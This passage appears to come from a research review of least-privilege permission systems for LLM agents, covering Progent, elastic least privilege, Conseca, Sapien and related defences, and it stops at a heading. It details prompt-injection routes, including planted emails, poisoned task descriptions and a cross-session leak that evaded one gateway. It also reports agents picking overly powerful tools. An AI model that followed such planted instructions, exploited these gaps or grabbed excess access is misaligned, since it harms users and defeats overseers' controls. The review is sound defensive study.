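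An attacker could try to avoid the forbidden pair by adding a step. The agent might read the file, write its contents into another document and share that internally, where someone else could pass it on. Forbidding the pair "read" and "share internally" would stop much normal office work, so the gateway also has a list of forbidden longer sequences. It refuses the last step of "read, write, share internally" even though it would allow each pair in that sequence.

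Muruaga proves that the method prevents every outcome the company wants to avoid, provided that each outcome requires both actions in at least one pair on the forbidden list. Once the gateway has recorded one action in a pair, it refuses the other. The proof requires the list to be complete and the gateway to decide on one request at a time. If the gateway handled requests simultaneously, two helpers could each perform one action in a pair before it had recorded either.

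As an exception, the gateway lifts the ban on a pair of actions if the task declared at the start of the session explicitly authorises both. Without this exception, an agent couldn't fulfil a request to read a report and email it to a client, but the protection is therefore weakest in tasks that already contain the dangerous combination. The bans on longer sequences stay in place, and a separate check refuses action types and resources that the declared task doesn't cover.

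Muruaga tested the system by assuming that the attacker already controlled the model. The test inserted AgentDojo's own attack call directly after the agent's first legitimate tool call, so the model could not refuse it. Muruaga ran 609 pairs of a user task and an attack, each with and without the gateway.

| Aim of the attack | Success without the gateway | Success with the gateway | What got through |
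|---|---|---|---|
| Sending out data or money | 75–100%, depending on the type of work | 0% | Nothing |
| Deleting or removing things | 38.6% | 4.0% | 4 file deletions |
| Tampering with calendars, bookings or payments | 90.5% | 12.1% | 12 calendar events and 2 changes to scheduled payments |

The rates without the gateway are below 100% because some attacks failed for other reasons, such as needing data the agent hadn't yet read. With the gateway, 18 of the 609 attacks (3.0%) succeeded.

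The calendar and payment attacks got through because the gateway's categories were too coarse. Creating a calendar event and the user's legitimate task were both "write" actions, so the gateway couldn't distinguish them. The file deletions got through because nobody had put "read" followed by "delete" on the forbidden list.

Muruaga considers neither problem a core limitation, since finer categories and a longer list would fix these cases. That seems too generous, because the proof depends on a complete list. With the full list, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data in InjecAgent, another set of attacks. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded. A company writing rules for its own systems wouldn't have a benchmark for finding the pair it had forgotten.

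Labels can fail in the same way. In a third benchmark, Agent Security Bench, 60 of 200 "stealthy" attacks got through because two tools that export data were labeled "write". With the right label, the existing rules would have stopped those attacks.

Checking history also does little to stop a single action that is harmful on its own. With the full list of forbidden pairs in place, 60.4% of InjecAgent's 510 "direct harm" attacks still succeeded. Each needed only one permitted action, so there was no combination to refuse. Muruaga leaves these attacks to systems that check the details of each call, as PAuth and ToolFence do.

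The gateway also made agents less useful. Muruaga measured this separately with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 pairs of tasks and attacks. The share of user tasks they completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused all actions that required human approval, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person approving them. Under the stricter setting, completion fell most on banking tasks, from 68.8% to 50.0%.

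A determined attacker could also spread the actions across sessions. Muruaga designed 24 attack variants for someone who knew exactly how the system worked, and the gateway blocked 23. The other variant succeeded by reading the data in one session and sending it in the next, because each session starts with an empty history. This weakness particularly affects task-scoped credentials. If every small task begins a new session, an agent that remembers earlier work can read a private document during one task and email its contents during another, with a correct credential each time. Stopping this would require a history that outlasts the credentials, which Muruaga leaves to future work.

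## What happens when a task turns out to need more access?

The issuer can refuse the extra access, ask a person to approve it, or widen the grant automatically within fixed limits. Progent, a system that several research groups have tested, tightens an agent's permissions automatically and requires approval only to widen them. A newer proposal, elastic least privilege, would let agents widen their own access up to a limit but count the added access against a budget. Its developers have so far tested only part of the idea, without a working budget.

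### Why the first grant is often too small

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which nobody could have written the right grant at the start. A user asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice headed "TODOs for the week". Until the agent opens the email, the only permission it clearly needs is to search for it. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent emails to be posted to the user's Slack account, which takes three more tools. One of those emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. Both the real need for more access and the attacker's demand for it reach the agent as text returned by a tool.

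Zhou and Zhang distinguish filling in a choice that the grant already allows from expanding the grant. Suppose a user lets an agent send a report to the contact at a partner company. If a trusted directory lists Alice as the contact, the agent can fill in her name without expanding the grant. If a document asks the agent to copy in Bob as well, that would be new access, which the document can't authorize.

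An agent's request for more access may also result more from its plan than from the task. Zhou and Zhang therefore want the agent to look first for another adequate plan that works within its current grant. If there is none, it can propose a specific extension, offer a reduced result or ask the user to clarify.

### Refusing, asking and widening

Refusing extra access is simple, and no planted instruction can get around the refusal. But Alice's list would not get done, and neither would many ordinary tasks, because issuers often leave out a permission that a task needs.

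An approval step can let a task continue when it needs more access. ToolFence, by Li and colleagues, blocks a call that no rule covers and records it, with its exact arguments, as a pending proposal. The proposal has no effect until it is approved, and tool output cannot count as approval. After approval, the system adds a rule and a usage limit for that exact call, and the agent must propose the action again.

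The weak point is the approver, who may be tired, busy or misled by the agent's account of why it needs access. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. This doesn't show that people approve dangerous requests, since most of the prompts were probably harmless, but someone who says yes that often has little reason to keep reading the prompts. Zhou and Zhang suggest asking less often by reusing an approval while its conditions still hold and grouping related operations into one request.

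Widening a credential's access automatically avoids an interruption, but the issuer may treat an attacker's request the same way as the user's. Safety therefore depends on the limits placed on automatic widening.

### How Progent separates narrowing from widening

A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to a named tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. Prohibitions take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent gets a message explaining the refusal, so it can try something else.

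A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before it has seen anything an attacker could have written. After each tool call, the model decides whether the policy might need to change. It decides this without seeing the result of the call, which may contain planted text. It reads the result and writes a new policy only if it decides that a change might be needed.

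An SMT solver, a program that settles questions of logic, then compares the new policy with the old one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ counts as narrower (or unchanged) when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. Progent applies these changes at once. Anything else counts as widening and needs approval, even if the new policy also removes some permissions. The owner can have Progent approve every widening, refuse every widening, follow a rule for each tool or ask a person. The table shows how this works for Alice's list.

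| What the agent has just done | Change the model proposes | Solver's result | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read Alice's list | Allow reading emails, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages | Wider | Waits for approval |
| Looked up the user's Slack name | Allow Slack messages only to that name | Narrower | Applies at once |
| Read the recent emails, including the planted one | Allow forwarding the inbox, if the model is fooled | Wider | Waits for approval |

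The planted email may fool the model, but it can't add a permission unnoticed, because the solver compares only the rules. The solver doesn't check whether a narrower policy is correct. If a planted message gave the attacker's Slack name as the user's, restricting messages to that name would count as narrower and take effect without review. This would add no permission, because the previous policy allowed messages to anyone, but the summary could still go to the attacker.

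### What the tests of Progent found

In the latest version of their paper, from May 2026, Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o to run the agent and write the policies. The success rate of attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the attacks that still worked used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

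The researchers set Progent to approve every widening of the policy, as a careless user might, so these results don't depend on anyone refusing a bad request. The protection came from GPT-4o, which wrote sensible policies and rarely added the attacker's call to them. Planted text aimed at the model that updates the policy raised the attack success rate only slightly.

The researchers also tested Progent with different ways of handling requests for more access. When Progent kept the first policy for the whole task, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time. Approving every policy update improved both security and task completion, since many updates narrow the policy. Of the automatic settings, the attack rate was lowest when Progent applied updates that narrowed the policy and refused any that widened it.

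No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every change that widened it. But the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject any change that added a malicious address, and real reviewers would probably do worse.

Only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo widened the agent's access. This is encouraging, but the share of tasks that need approval could be higher, because one task can have several updates. If updates were independent, a task with ten of them would have a 46% chance of needing at least one approval. The figure is probably also low because a general rule let the agent use non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task. An issuer that controlled reading more tightly would have to request approval more often.

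*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined Progent with newer models. It takes the tasks from AgentDojo and tests whether a defence would allow thousands of calls that the agent might have made but didn't. It weights each unneeded call by its potential harm, so an irreversible payment counts 27 times as much as an unnecessary look at the user's own data.

With Claude Sonnet 5 writing and updating the policies, Progent allowed 10.3% of the unneeded calls by weight, compared with 16.0% when it kept the first policy. It allowed about the same share of needed calls either way (90% with updates and 89% without). In this test, updating the policy helped mainly by removing permissions, although the more obvious reason to update it is that a task needs more access.

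Progent allowed every call in the benchmark's own solution for only 70 of the 92 tasks that Ajar could score. Yet in separate runs, an agent using Progent completed 87.6% of all 97 tasks, the same share as without it. Agents can often complete a task with different calls, which may explain the difference. Completion fell to 82.5% when a weaker issuer, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the policies.

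Narrowing an agent's access can also create the next request for more. Ajar found 16 calls that Progent allowed at one point in a task and refused at another, although each was legitimate both times. For example, whether Progent allowed an update to a standing order depended on the sequence of the agent's earlier steps. Restoring access after narrowing it counts as widening, so the user may have to approve something that the first policy already permitted.

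### Agents often reach for more power than they need

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives approvers reason to doubt that an agent needs more access just because it asks. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios, each with one task and six tools. Any of them can complete the task, but three have much more power than it requires. In one scenario the agent must change an employee's manager. It can go through the normal personnel system, with its checks and notifications, or write directly to the employee database and bypass them.

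The ordinary tools sometimes return a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The benchmark counts it as a mistake if the agent uses a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models made this mistake in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

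Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 scenarios after one ordinary tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. An issuer that widened access whenever an agent got stuck would therefore grant a lot of access that the task didn't need. The tools were simulated and the failures scripted, so rates in real use may differ.

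General safety training didn't fix the tendency to choose needlessly powerful tools. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained to refuse harmful requests, its refusals rose from 21.6% to 85.8% on a separate test, but its rate of choosing such tools also rose, from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at the problem worked better, cutting the rate for Qwen3-8B to 27.0%.

### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose that agents rent extra access. Each agent keeps a small amount of standing access, its "baseline", and can take on more without asking anyone, up to a limit set by its owner. They call this limit the "envelope", which corresponds to the role ceiling in this report. They use "ceiling" instead for the organisation's list of forbidden combinations, plus a few operations that no agent may perform, such as deleting a repository.

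The agent gets each extra permission as a lease, with a credential that expires when the lease does. In the paper's example, a lease for reading lasts at most 60 minutes and one for writing at most 20. Each lease uses up part of a budget that refills steadily, and the agent can return a permission early to stop using the budget for it. If the budget runs out, the issuer withdraws everything above the baseline. If a request is within the limits but the budget can't cover it, the request goes to the owner.

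The price per minute for everything the agent holds above its baseline is

ρ = s × Σ (h × w)

where the sum runs over the extra permissions.

- w is the power of a permission. The paper suggests 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or other people's access.
- h is a surcharge for repeated requests. It starts at 1 and goes up with every recent request, including refused ones. In the example, each earlier request adds 0.25, and that addition halves every 30 minutes.
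- s rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. It equals 1 ÷ (1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of the combination that the session already contains.

The paper's main forbidden combination is the one in Meta's Rule of Two: untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change or send things. The value of s is 1.5 when one of these three properties is present and 3 when two are. The issuer refuses to add the third, even if the agent could pay for it. A property stays with the session after the permission that introduced it ends, because the agent may still remember what it read.

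The coding assistant's next job is to fix a failing build in a public repository. Its baseline lets it read public issues, which are untrusted input, so s starts at 1.5 and reading the code costs 1.5 units a minute. Write access to the public repository would also let it send information out, which raises s to 3. Reading and writing together then cost 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute.

In the paper's example, the assistant spends six minutes reading the code to find the fault. It then requests write access, and the surcharge for a second request brings the price to about 14 units a minute. It finishes the repair six minutes later and returns both permissions.

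| Plan | Calculation | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|
| Read for 6 minutes, add writing for 6 minutes, then return both | 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 | 93 |
| Request both at the start and hold them for 20 minutes | 20 × 12 | 240 |
| Request both at the start and return them after 12 minutes | 12 × 12 | 144 |

The last row isn't in the paper. It shows that about two-thirds of the saving comes from returning permissions promptly and a third from asking for them in steps. The example budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 a minute, which is enough for any of these plans, so nothing forces the assistant to choose the one that uses the fewest units.

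These figures come from a short simulation. Parkinson and colleagues chose its parameters to illustrate the model and assumed the assistant's choices instead of observing a real agent.

They also simulated an attack like the one on the GitHub assistant. A planted issue leads the agent to request read access to one private repository a minute. The price climbs from 3.5 units a minute to 49.3 by the eighth repository, and the agent can't afford the ninth. The owner then receives a single request for 22 private repositories from an agent assigned to summarise issues. About ten minutes later the budget runs out, and the issuer withdraws all eight permissions.

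By then the agent has had access to each of the eight repositories for between 11 and 18 minutes, long enough to copy them. It can't publish what it has read because the forbidden combination blocks the pull request regardless of budget. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the budget limits exposure rather than harm, since a disclosure can take seconds. They want irreversible actions to be prohibited or to need approval each time.

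The budget guarantees a limit on an agent's extra access, even if the agent is hostile and ignores every price. Over any period, the power an agent holds above its baseline, multiplied by the minutes it holds it, can't exceed the budget at the start plus whatever the refill and the owner have added, though a delay in revoking credentials could add a little. The surcharges and visible prices are meant to make the agent prefer less access, but they work only if the agent responds to them, so they add no guarantee of their own.

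### Do agents respond to the price?

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on the 544 ToolPrivBench scenarios. They added a note to each tool's description giving its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. In some runs, they also told the agent to use the least powerful tool and to retry after an error. The first call to each ordinary tool failed and the second worked, so the agent never needed a powerful tool.

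The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model that improved most.

| What the model was given | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Costs | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Costs alone halved the first figure but barely changed the other two. In one scenario about publishing an article, the model without costs tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With costs, it tried all three ordinary tools once each before using the same powerful one. With both costs and the instruction, it retried the first tool, and the retry worked.

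Results for the other models varied. Showing costs reduced early use of powerful tools in every model where this was a measurable problem. A note of the same length about response times didn't, so the models were reacting to the content. But for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the instruction alone led to at least as many safe completions as the instruction and costs together. Llama 3.1 8B completed 45.2% of tasks when it saw costs, down from 82.0% without them, largely because it called nonexistent tools in 296 scenarios, up from 96.

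An issuer that shows prices should therefore also tell the agent how to act on them, and it still has to enforce its limits. The prices in this experiment were only labels. The models had no budget and no leases to return, so the experiment doesn't show whether a real budget would make them more careful or just stop them from finishing their tasks.

### Arbitrary prices, drained budgets and blocked work

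Elastic least privilege is open to the objection that its weights are arbitrary, since there is no natural reason to weight writing three times as heavily as reading. Parkinson and colleagues reply that the order of the weights matters more than their size, and that the guarantees hold for any positive weights. This is true, but the weights also determine how often work stops and how much an attacker can reach before it does. The categories are also coarse, since reading a private file has the same weight however sensitive the file is.

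A misled agent can also deliberately drain the budget, which blocks legitimate work. Parkinson and colleagues treat this as a loss of availability rather than a breach of security, and note that a budget that runs out during a simple task is a warning sign. It could still be a serious nuisance for the user. At 5 units a minute, an empty budget takes two hours to refill. The issuer accepts a request only if the budget could cover ten minutes of the new access, so an assistant that needed to read and write code would wait at least 24 minutes, and longer once the extra units for recent requests are added. The owner can approve a top-up, but that brings back the interruptions the budget was meant to reduce.

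The forbidden combinations also block some legitimate work. Suppose a developer wants the agent to move code from a private repository to a public one after reading comments from strangers. The task involves all three of the Rule of Two's properties, so the issuer refuses it. Starting a new session doesn't help if it needs the same three. Either the owner has to approve an exception, or a trusted component has to clean the material and pass it to a separate session.

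Standing access could also gradually return. If an agent keeps leasing the same permission, the system proposes that the owner add it to the baseline, so the agent no longer has to lease it. Each addition may be reasonable, but together they can recreate the broad access the scheme was meant to replace. Parkinson and colleagues recognise this risk and propose removing unused baseline permissions.

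### Access that arrives without a request

An agent can also gain access by acquiring something new during the task, such as an account, a rented computer or another agent. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to spend $20 on one cloud computer with read-only access. The order, payment and delivery are all correct, so every check on the purchase passes, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential that gives the agent far more power than anyone meant to grant.

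Spending limits don't stop an agent from gaining extra access, because access can be free. An agent limited to one helper could sign up for four free ones under different names. Refunding a purchase doesn't remove the access either if the credential that came with it still works.

Neither system described above detects this. Progent's solver compares the tool calls that two policies allow. If the policy already allows the agent to rent a computer, getting the computer doesn't change the policy, so the solver finds no widening. The elastic budget has a similar gap, because the issuer can deduct only for permissions it has a record of, and it would have no record of an administrator's credential that came from a cloud provider.

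Zhu and Wang propose treating delivery and use as separate decisions. A broker quarantines whatever the agent has acquired. Another component checks the provider's records to see what the new resource can do, and the system then decides whether the task's limits allow it. If they do, the agent gets a reference that works only through the broker, never the credential itself. If the records are missing or unclear, the resource stays in quarantine. Some cloud providers already apply part of this idea. Amazon, for example, requires one permission to start a computer and another to give it a particular role.

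In Zhu and Wang's tests, a reference version accepted all 20 legitimate sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a further test with real software containers, both legitimate cases ran, and none of the 16 unsafe cases started a container without authorisation. Zhu and Wang specified these cases in advance, so the results mainly show that the software follows its rules. The rules protect a company only if the provider's records are accurate and complete and the agent can't get a credential without going through the broker.

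## What if the task description is false or poisoned?

An issuer given a false task description will usually grant the access it calls for, and the service will accept the credential because it is genuine. Noyan concedes that the trained classifier "will faithfully over-grant on a poisoned description". One defense is to let the issuer read only text that an attacker can't have written. This works well unless the details of the task are in an email or on a web page. Another is to set limits that apply regardless of the description, but these are much looser than a correct grant for the task.

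A false description could give an agent more than four times as much access as an honest one. Noyan explains that, in the worst case, a manipulated classifier grants everything up to the role ceiling except forbidden combinations. The average ceiling is 22.35 risk points, compared with the 4.85 that an agent keeps when descriptions are honest.

Stricter enforcement doesn't help, since even the guarantee in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) doesn't cover unsafe actions that the rules permit.

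### How a false description reaches the issuer

An employee, or someone who has taken over an employee's account, can give an innocent reason for a harmful job. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a Google system that writes a policy for each task. They state that the system doesn't check whether the task itself is harmful.

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* explains that comparing an agent's calls with its task can't expose an impostor, because the impostor sets the task and the calls match it. In a synthetic test with twelve users, detectors that looked for impostors by their behaviour caught only 7% to 24% of them, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

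The role ceiling still applies when the task description is false, so an accountant who lies about a task can't obtain an engineer's access. But Noyan points out that an attacker who controls the agent can wait until a highly privileged user gives it a task.

An attacker's text can also end up in an honest user's task description. When a session grows too long for the model to read at once, the agent's software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) studies how an issuer's policy changes when such a summary replaces the user's next request. If the agent read a planted issue earlier in the session, the summary may put the attacker's instruction where the issuer expects only the user's words.

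Sometimes the user's own request leads the agent to an attacker's text. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it. If the agent finds a guide from a fake source, the harmful commands in it look like part of the task, so the attacker doesn't have to override the user's request.

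An agent that delegates work also writes a task description. After reading a planted issue, the coding assistant might ask a helper to compare the bug with code in the private repositories. An issuer that reads this request can't tell that a stranger prompted it. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar circularity, in which the model that needs authority also produces the policy that governs it.

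*Authority Is Not a String* describes a related case in which several agents repair a program under a shared policy. The issuer wrote the policy before any agent read planted text, but the policy can't stop the agent called Runner from misusing a permission that the task includes only for the repair.

Tool descriptions can also mislead the issuer. A server's owner can choose names and descriptions that make a harmful tool look trustworthy. *MCP-DPT* (2026), which classifies attacks on MCP and defences against them, lists this as server metadata poisoning. Even honest descriptions may not help much. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 tools and found that only 7% of their descriptions mentioned security restrictions. Noyan's classifier avoids this problem because it picks from a fixed list of 15 permissions and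 never reads a tool's description.

A harmful job can also be split into several tasks whose descriptions are all true. One task might copy customer records into an internal document, and another might publish that document a week later. An issuer that judges each task separately has little reason to refuse either. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026), a model acting as judge recognised the combined harm in all three split attacks tested, though three cases are too few to rely on.

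### Conseca and trusted context

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposed protecting the issuer by controlling its input. Its system, Conseca, gives a language model the user's request, the tool documentation and some "trusted context", information that the developer believes attackers can't alter. The model writes a rule for each operation, along with a reason that a person can check. Ordinary code then checks every action against the rules. The agent may later read emails and files from strangers, but the model that writes the rules never receives their contents.

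In one example, Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and reply to any that are urgent. The trusted context includes her username and a list of email addresses. The resulting policy lets the agent send email only from Alice's account, only to addresses at work.com and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and it doesn't let the agent delete anything. A planted email can't change these rules, though it could still lead the agent to send a colleague something harmful.

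More trusted context allows tighter rules. If the issuer knows which addresses belong to Alice's team, it can allow replies only to those addresses instead of to everyone at the company. But an attacker might be able to exploit each addition. Tsai and Bagdasarian note that an email address can be long enough to contain instructions. Their prototype also treated file and folder names as trusted, and a stranger may have chosen the name of a file that Alice downloaded.

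A test of Conseca used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 20 tasks involving files and email. On average, the agent completed 14 tasks with no policy and 12 with Conseca. With a fixed policy that blocked every change, it completed none, because every task required changing something.

The researchers also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorise emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had told the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails.

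A single planted email is weak evidence. Conseca also checks each action separately, so its designers acknowledge that it could let an agent flood someone's inbox with individually acceptable emails. Google Cloud nevertheless now uses the design in a commercial product to check agents' proposed tool calls, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*.

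### When the details lie in untrusted material

Tsai and Bagdasarian give "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email" as an example of a request that Conseca handles badly. The issuer can't read the email, so it has to guess which permissions the tasks will need.

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* reports that a plan based only on the user's objective removed about 93% of attack success on AgentDojo, but that at least 15% of legitimate tasks needed a tool the plan left out.

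Sapien, which Tsai and Bagdasarian also helped design, lets the issuer postpone part of the decision. Its policy model starts with only the request and the tool documentation. Suppose the user asks the agent to refund whoever sent them money last week. The model can write a rule requiring the agent to list the transactions first, then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in the list. Software uses the transaction data only in a fixed check, so the data can't alter the rule.

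This still requires correct data. Shivakumar and colleagues point out that if an attacker compromises a trusted directory, a checker can follow its lookup rule correctly and still approve the wrong address.

If the user asks the agent to do the tasks on a to-do list, Sapien leaves a gap in the policy until the agent fetches the list. The policy model then reads the list and writes rules for its tasks. The researchers compared this with a simpler issuer that had to choose all the tools in advance. In one AgentDojo task, that issuer withheld permission to send email because the user hadn't mentioned it, and the task failed because the emailed to-do list required a reply. After the agent had read the list, Sapien allowed it to email only the list's sender.

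Anyone who can edit the list can therefore influence the permissions. Tiffany and colleagues argue that this respects the user's intent, because the user delegated the task to the list as if its text were part of the request. This argument is reasonable if only the user can edit the list, but it is much less convincing for the installation guide in Kim and colleagues' example, since the user may know nothing about its author.

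Tiffany and colleagues measured Sapien's protection by assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent, then checking whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. If the policy model had to fill a gap using text the attacker controlled, they assumed it would permit everything. The table compares Sapien with a simple list of allowed tools for each task.

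| Test | Attacks blocked by a list of tools | Attacks blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32% | 65% |

Toolathlon's tasks are longer, and the attacks there use tools that the task needs. Over 80% of the attacks that got past Sapien in each test depended on the meaning of text, which fixed rules can't judge. For example, an agent compiling interview feedback could turn a rejection into a recommendation to hire. This group also includes cases where the policy model filled gaps from untrusted text.

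Sapien's agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than unrestricted agents did. Writing the policy took 43 to 100 seconds per task, which is long for a short job. The security results also assume that the user's request is genuine and that the model translates it faithfully, so they don't cover false requests.

Kim and colleagues instead keep untrusted text away from the more powerful agent. A second agent with restricted privileges reads the text, and the first agent receives a reference number in place of the text. The system also checks for untrusted data that could influence a sensitive operation. On AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded, and the share of tasks that agents completed securely rose from 28% to 56%, though they still failed to complete nearly half.

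The same problem arises whenever the user makes another request, because the agent may have read something hostile by then. The issuer could set the policy at the first request and keep it for the whole session. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* tested this in sessions with two requests and no attack. With a single policy, the agent completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 when the issuer wrote a new policy for each request.

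Christodorescu and colleagues describe a safer way to handle the second request, which is to erase the agent's context and work out new permissions from scratch. The agent then loses what it learned during the first task, including anything the user wanted it to remember.

### Testing issuers on hostile text

Noyan measured the classifier only on legitimate tasks, so its error rates don't show how often a description written to mislead it would succeed. Noyan leaves that test to future work. Other researchers have tested issuers that read hostile text, but the text was in material the agent retrieved rather than in the user's request.

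*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) lets a model read the results of earlier tool calls but limits what it can do with them. For each proposed call, the model fills in five fields, each with a few permitted values, and a fixed policy turns those values into a decision. Two fields, whether the user wants an action and whether the goal is clear, depend only on the user's request. The others cover how risky the action is, whether the tool suits the goal, and whether the request justifies the details of the call.

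In the paper's example, Alice asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500. The transaction history contains a planted instruction to pay Eve instead. The model marks the payment tool as suitable but Eve's account as unjustified, so the policy blocks the call. The agent gets an explanation and can then pay Bob.

The researchers tested MetaPermit in 7,545 cases, using five standard attack methods and two open models. No malicious tool call went through. MetaPermit also completed up to 109% more tasks than CaMeL and IPIGuard, two systems that plan the work before the agent reads untrusted material. Ma and colleagues say IPIGuard performs poorly when the next action depends on what a tool returns.

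This is good evidence for limiting what an issuer can output. But the attacks came from AgentDojo's standard set and weren't written specifically to manipulate MetaPermit's five fields. The researchers also assumed that an attacker couldn't change the user's request. An attacker who could would control the only text that the two protected fields depend on.

Browser agents raise a related problem because they can press the button that grants access. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) shows that text planted on a web page can lead them to approve access not mentioned in the task. The researchers added a gate that uses the task to determine which approval is permitted. It allowed all 73 authorised runs and, in a separate test, rejected all five approvals that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted for the wrong account.

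However, the gate recognises only two forms of task and permits nothing if the task is worded any other way. It also doesn't derive the scope from the task, which a real gate would have to do because an app can choose how much access to request.

### Limits that ignore the description

An organisation can reduce the influence of a false task description by limiting the permissions that any description can lead to. Surapani and colleagues suggest approving a template in advance for each common type of task. A false description might still result in the wrong template, but it couldn't create new permissions. Unusual tasks, however, won't fit any template.

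Fixed rules can also depend on where a request came from. One rule in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) prevents untrusted agents from using any tool above the lowest sensitivity level, no matter how they describe their work.

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) tested a handwritten policy whose only inputs were the proposed action and its scopes. No unauthorised actions went through when the researchers poisoned the agents' memory or hijacked an agent. But the policy had a false-positive rate of 46% in the hijacking test, so false claims can still disrupt legitimate work even when they can't be used to gain extra access. The same group wrote the policy and the answers used to grade it, so the lack of unauthorised actions mainly shows that the enforcement worked.

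Noyan tested how much protection remains if an attacker bypasses the classifier entirely. The agent then gets its department's whole role ceiling, minus whatever the rules against forbidden combinations remove. The table gives the results for all six departments of the invented company, with ceilings in the same risk points as before.

| Department | Role ceiling | Ceiling after the rules | Reduction | Legitimate tasks blocked |
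|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 26 | 23 | 11.5% | 9 of 150 (6%) |
| Data and analytics | 22 | 19 | 13.6% | 28 of 90 (31%) |
| Security | 26 | 23 | 11.5% | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Customer success | 21 | 21 | 0% | 0 of 120 |
| Finance | 19 | 19 | 0% | 0 of 90 |
| Legal and compliance | 16 | 16 | 0% | 0 of 60 |

In each of the first three departments, the rules removed only the permission to call outside websites, which is worth three points. This lowers the average ceiling across all 600 tasks from 22.35 points to 20.7, still far above the 4.85 left by the working classifier.

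The points may understate the benefit because each permission is scored separately. Removing a route to the outside makes it harder for an agent to leak a database, even if it can still read it. But finance is exempt from the rule against combining database access with external email, because it needs both. An agent given a false task description could therefore get both permissions there.

The rules blocked so many legitimate tasks because they depended on the whole role ceiling instead of what each task used. In the security department, 19 of the 20 blocked tasks needed an outside website but not a database. They lost web access only because the department's ceiling also included reading databases. In the data and analytics department, none of the 28 blocked tasks needed to read an uploaded file, but they lost web access because every department's ceiling includes reading uploaded files.

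Checking combinations at the moment of use, as Muruaga's gateway does, should let through 56 of the 57 legitimate tasks that the rules blocked, because those 56 don't need both halves of the forbidden pair.

Noyan didn't test this version. Testing it would require an agent that carries out the tasks. The dataset records what each task needs, but an agent might read a database unnecessarily and then be unable to open a website it needs. In tests with a live agent, Muruaga's gateway reduced the share of tasks completed.

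A check at the moment of use also leaves both credentials available, so an attacker who bypassed the check could use them together. Noyan therefore recommends applying the role ceiling and the classifier before the task starts, and checking forbidden combinations while the agent works.

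## Can an agent argue or trick its way to a wider grant?

An agent can argue or trick its way to a wider grant if the issuer accepts claims it can't check. Arguments don't affect a fixed rule, but the rule may block a good request if the justification depends on information the rule doesn't use. People aren't a reliable fallback either. In one study, they refused fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had already seen. The most successful defences so far compare the request with something the agent can't control, such as the user's original task.

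### Why false reasons work

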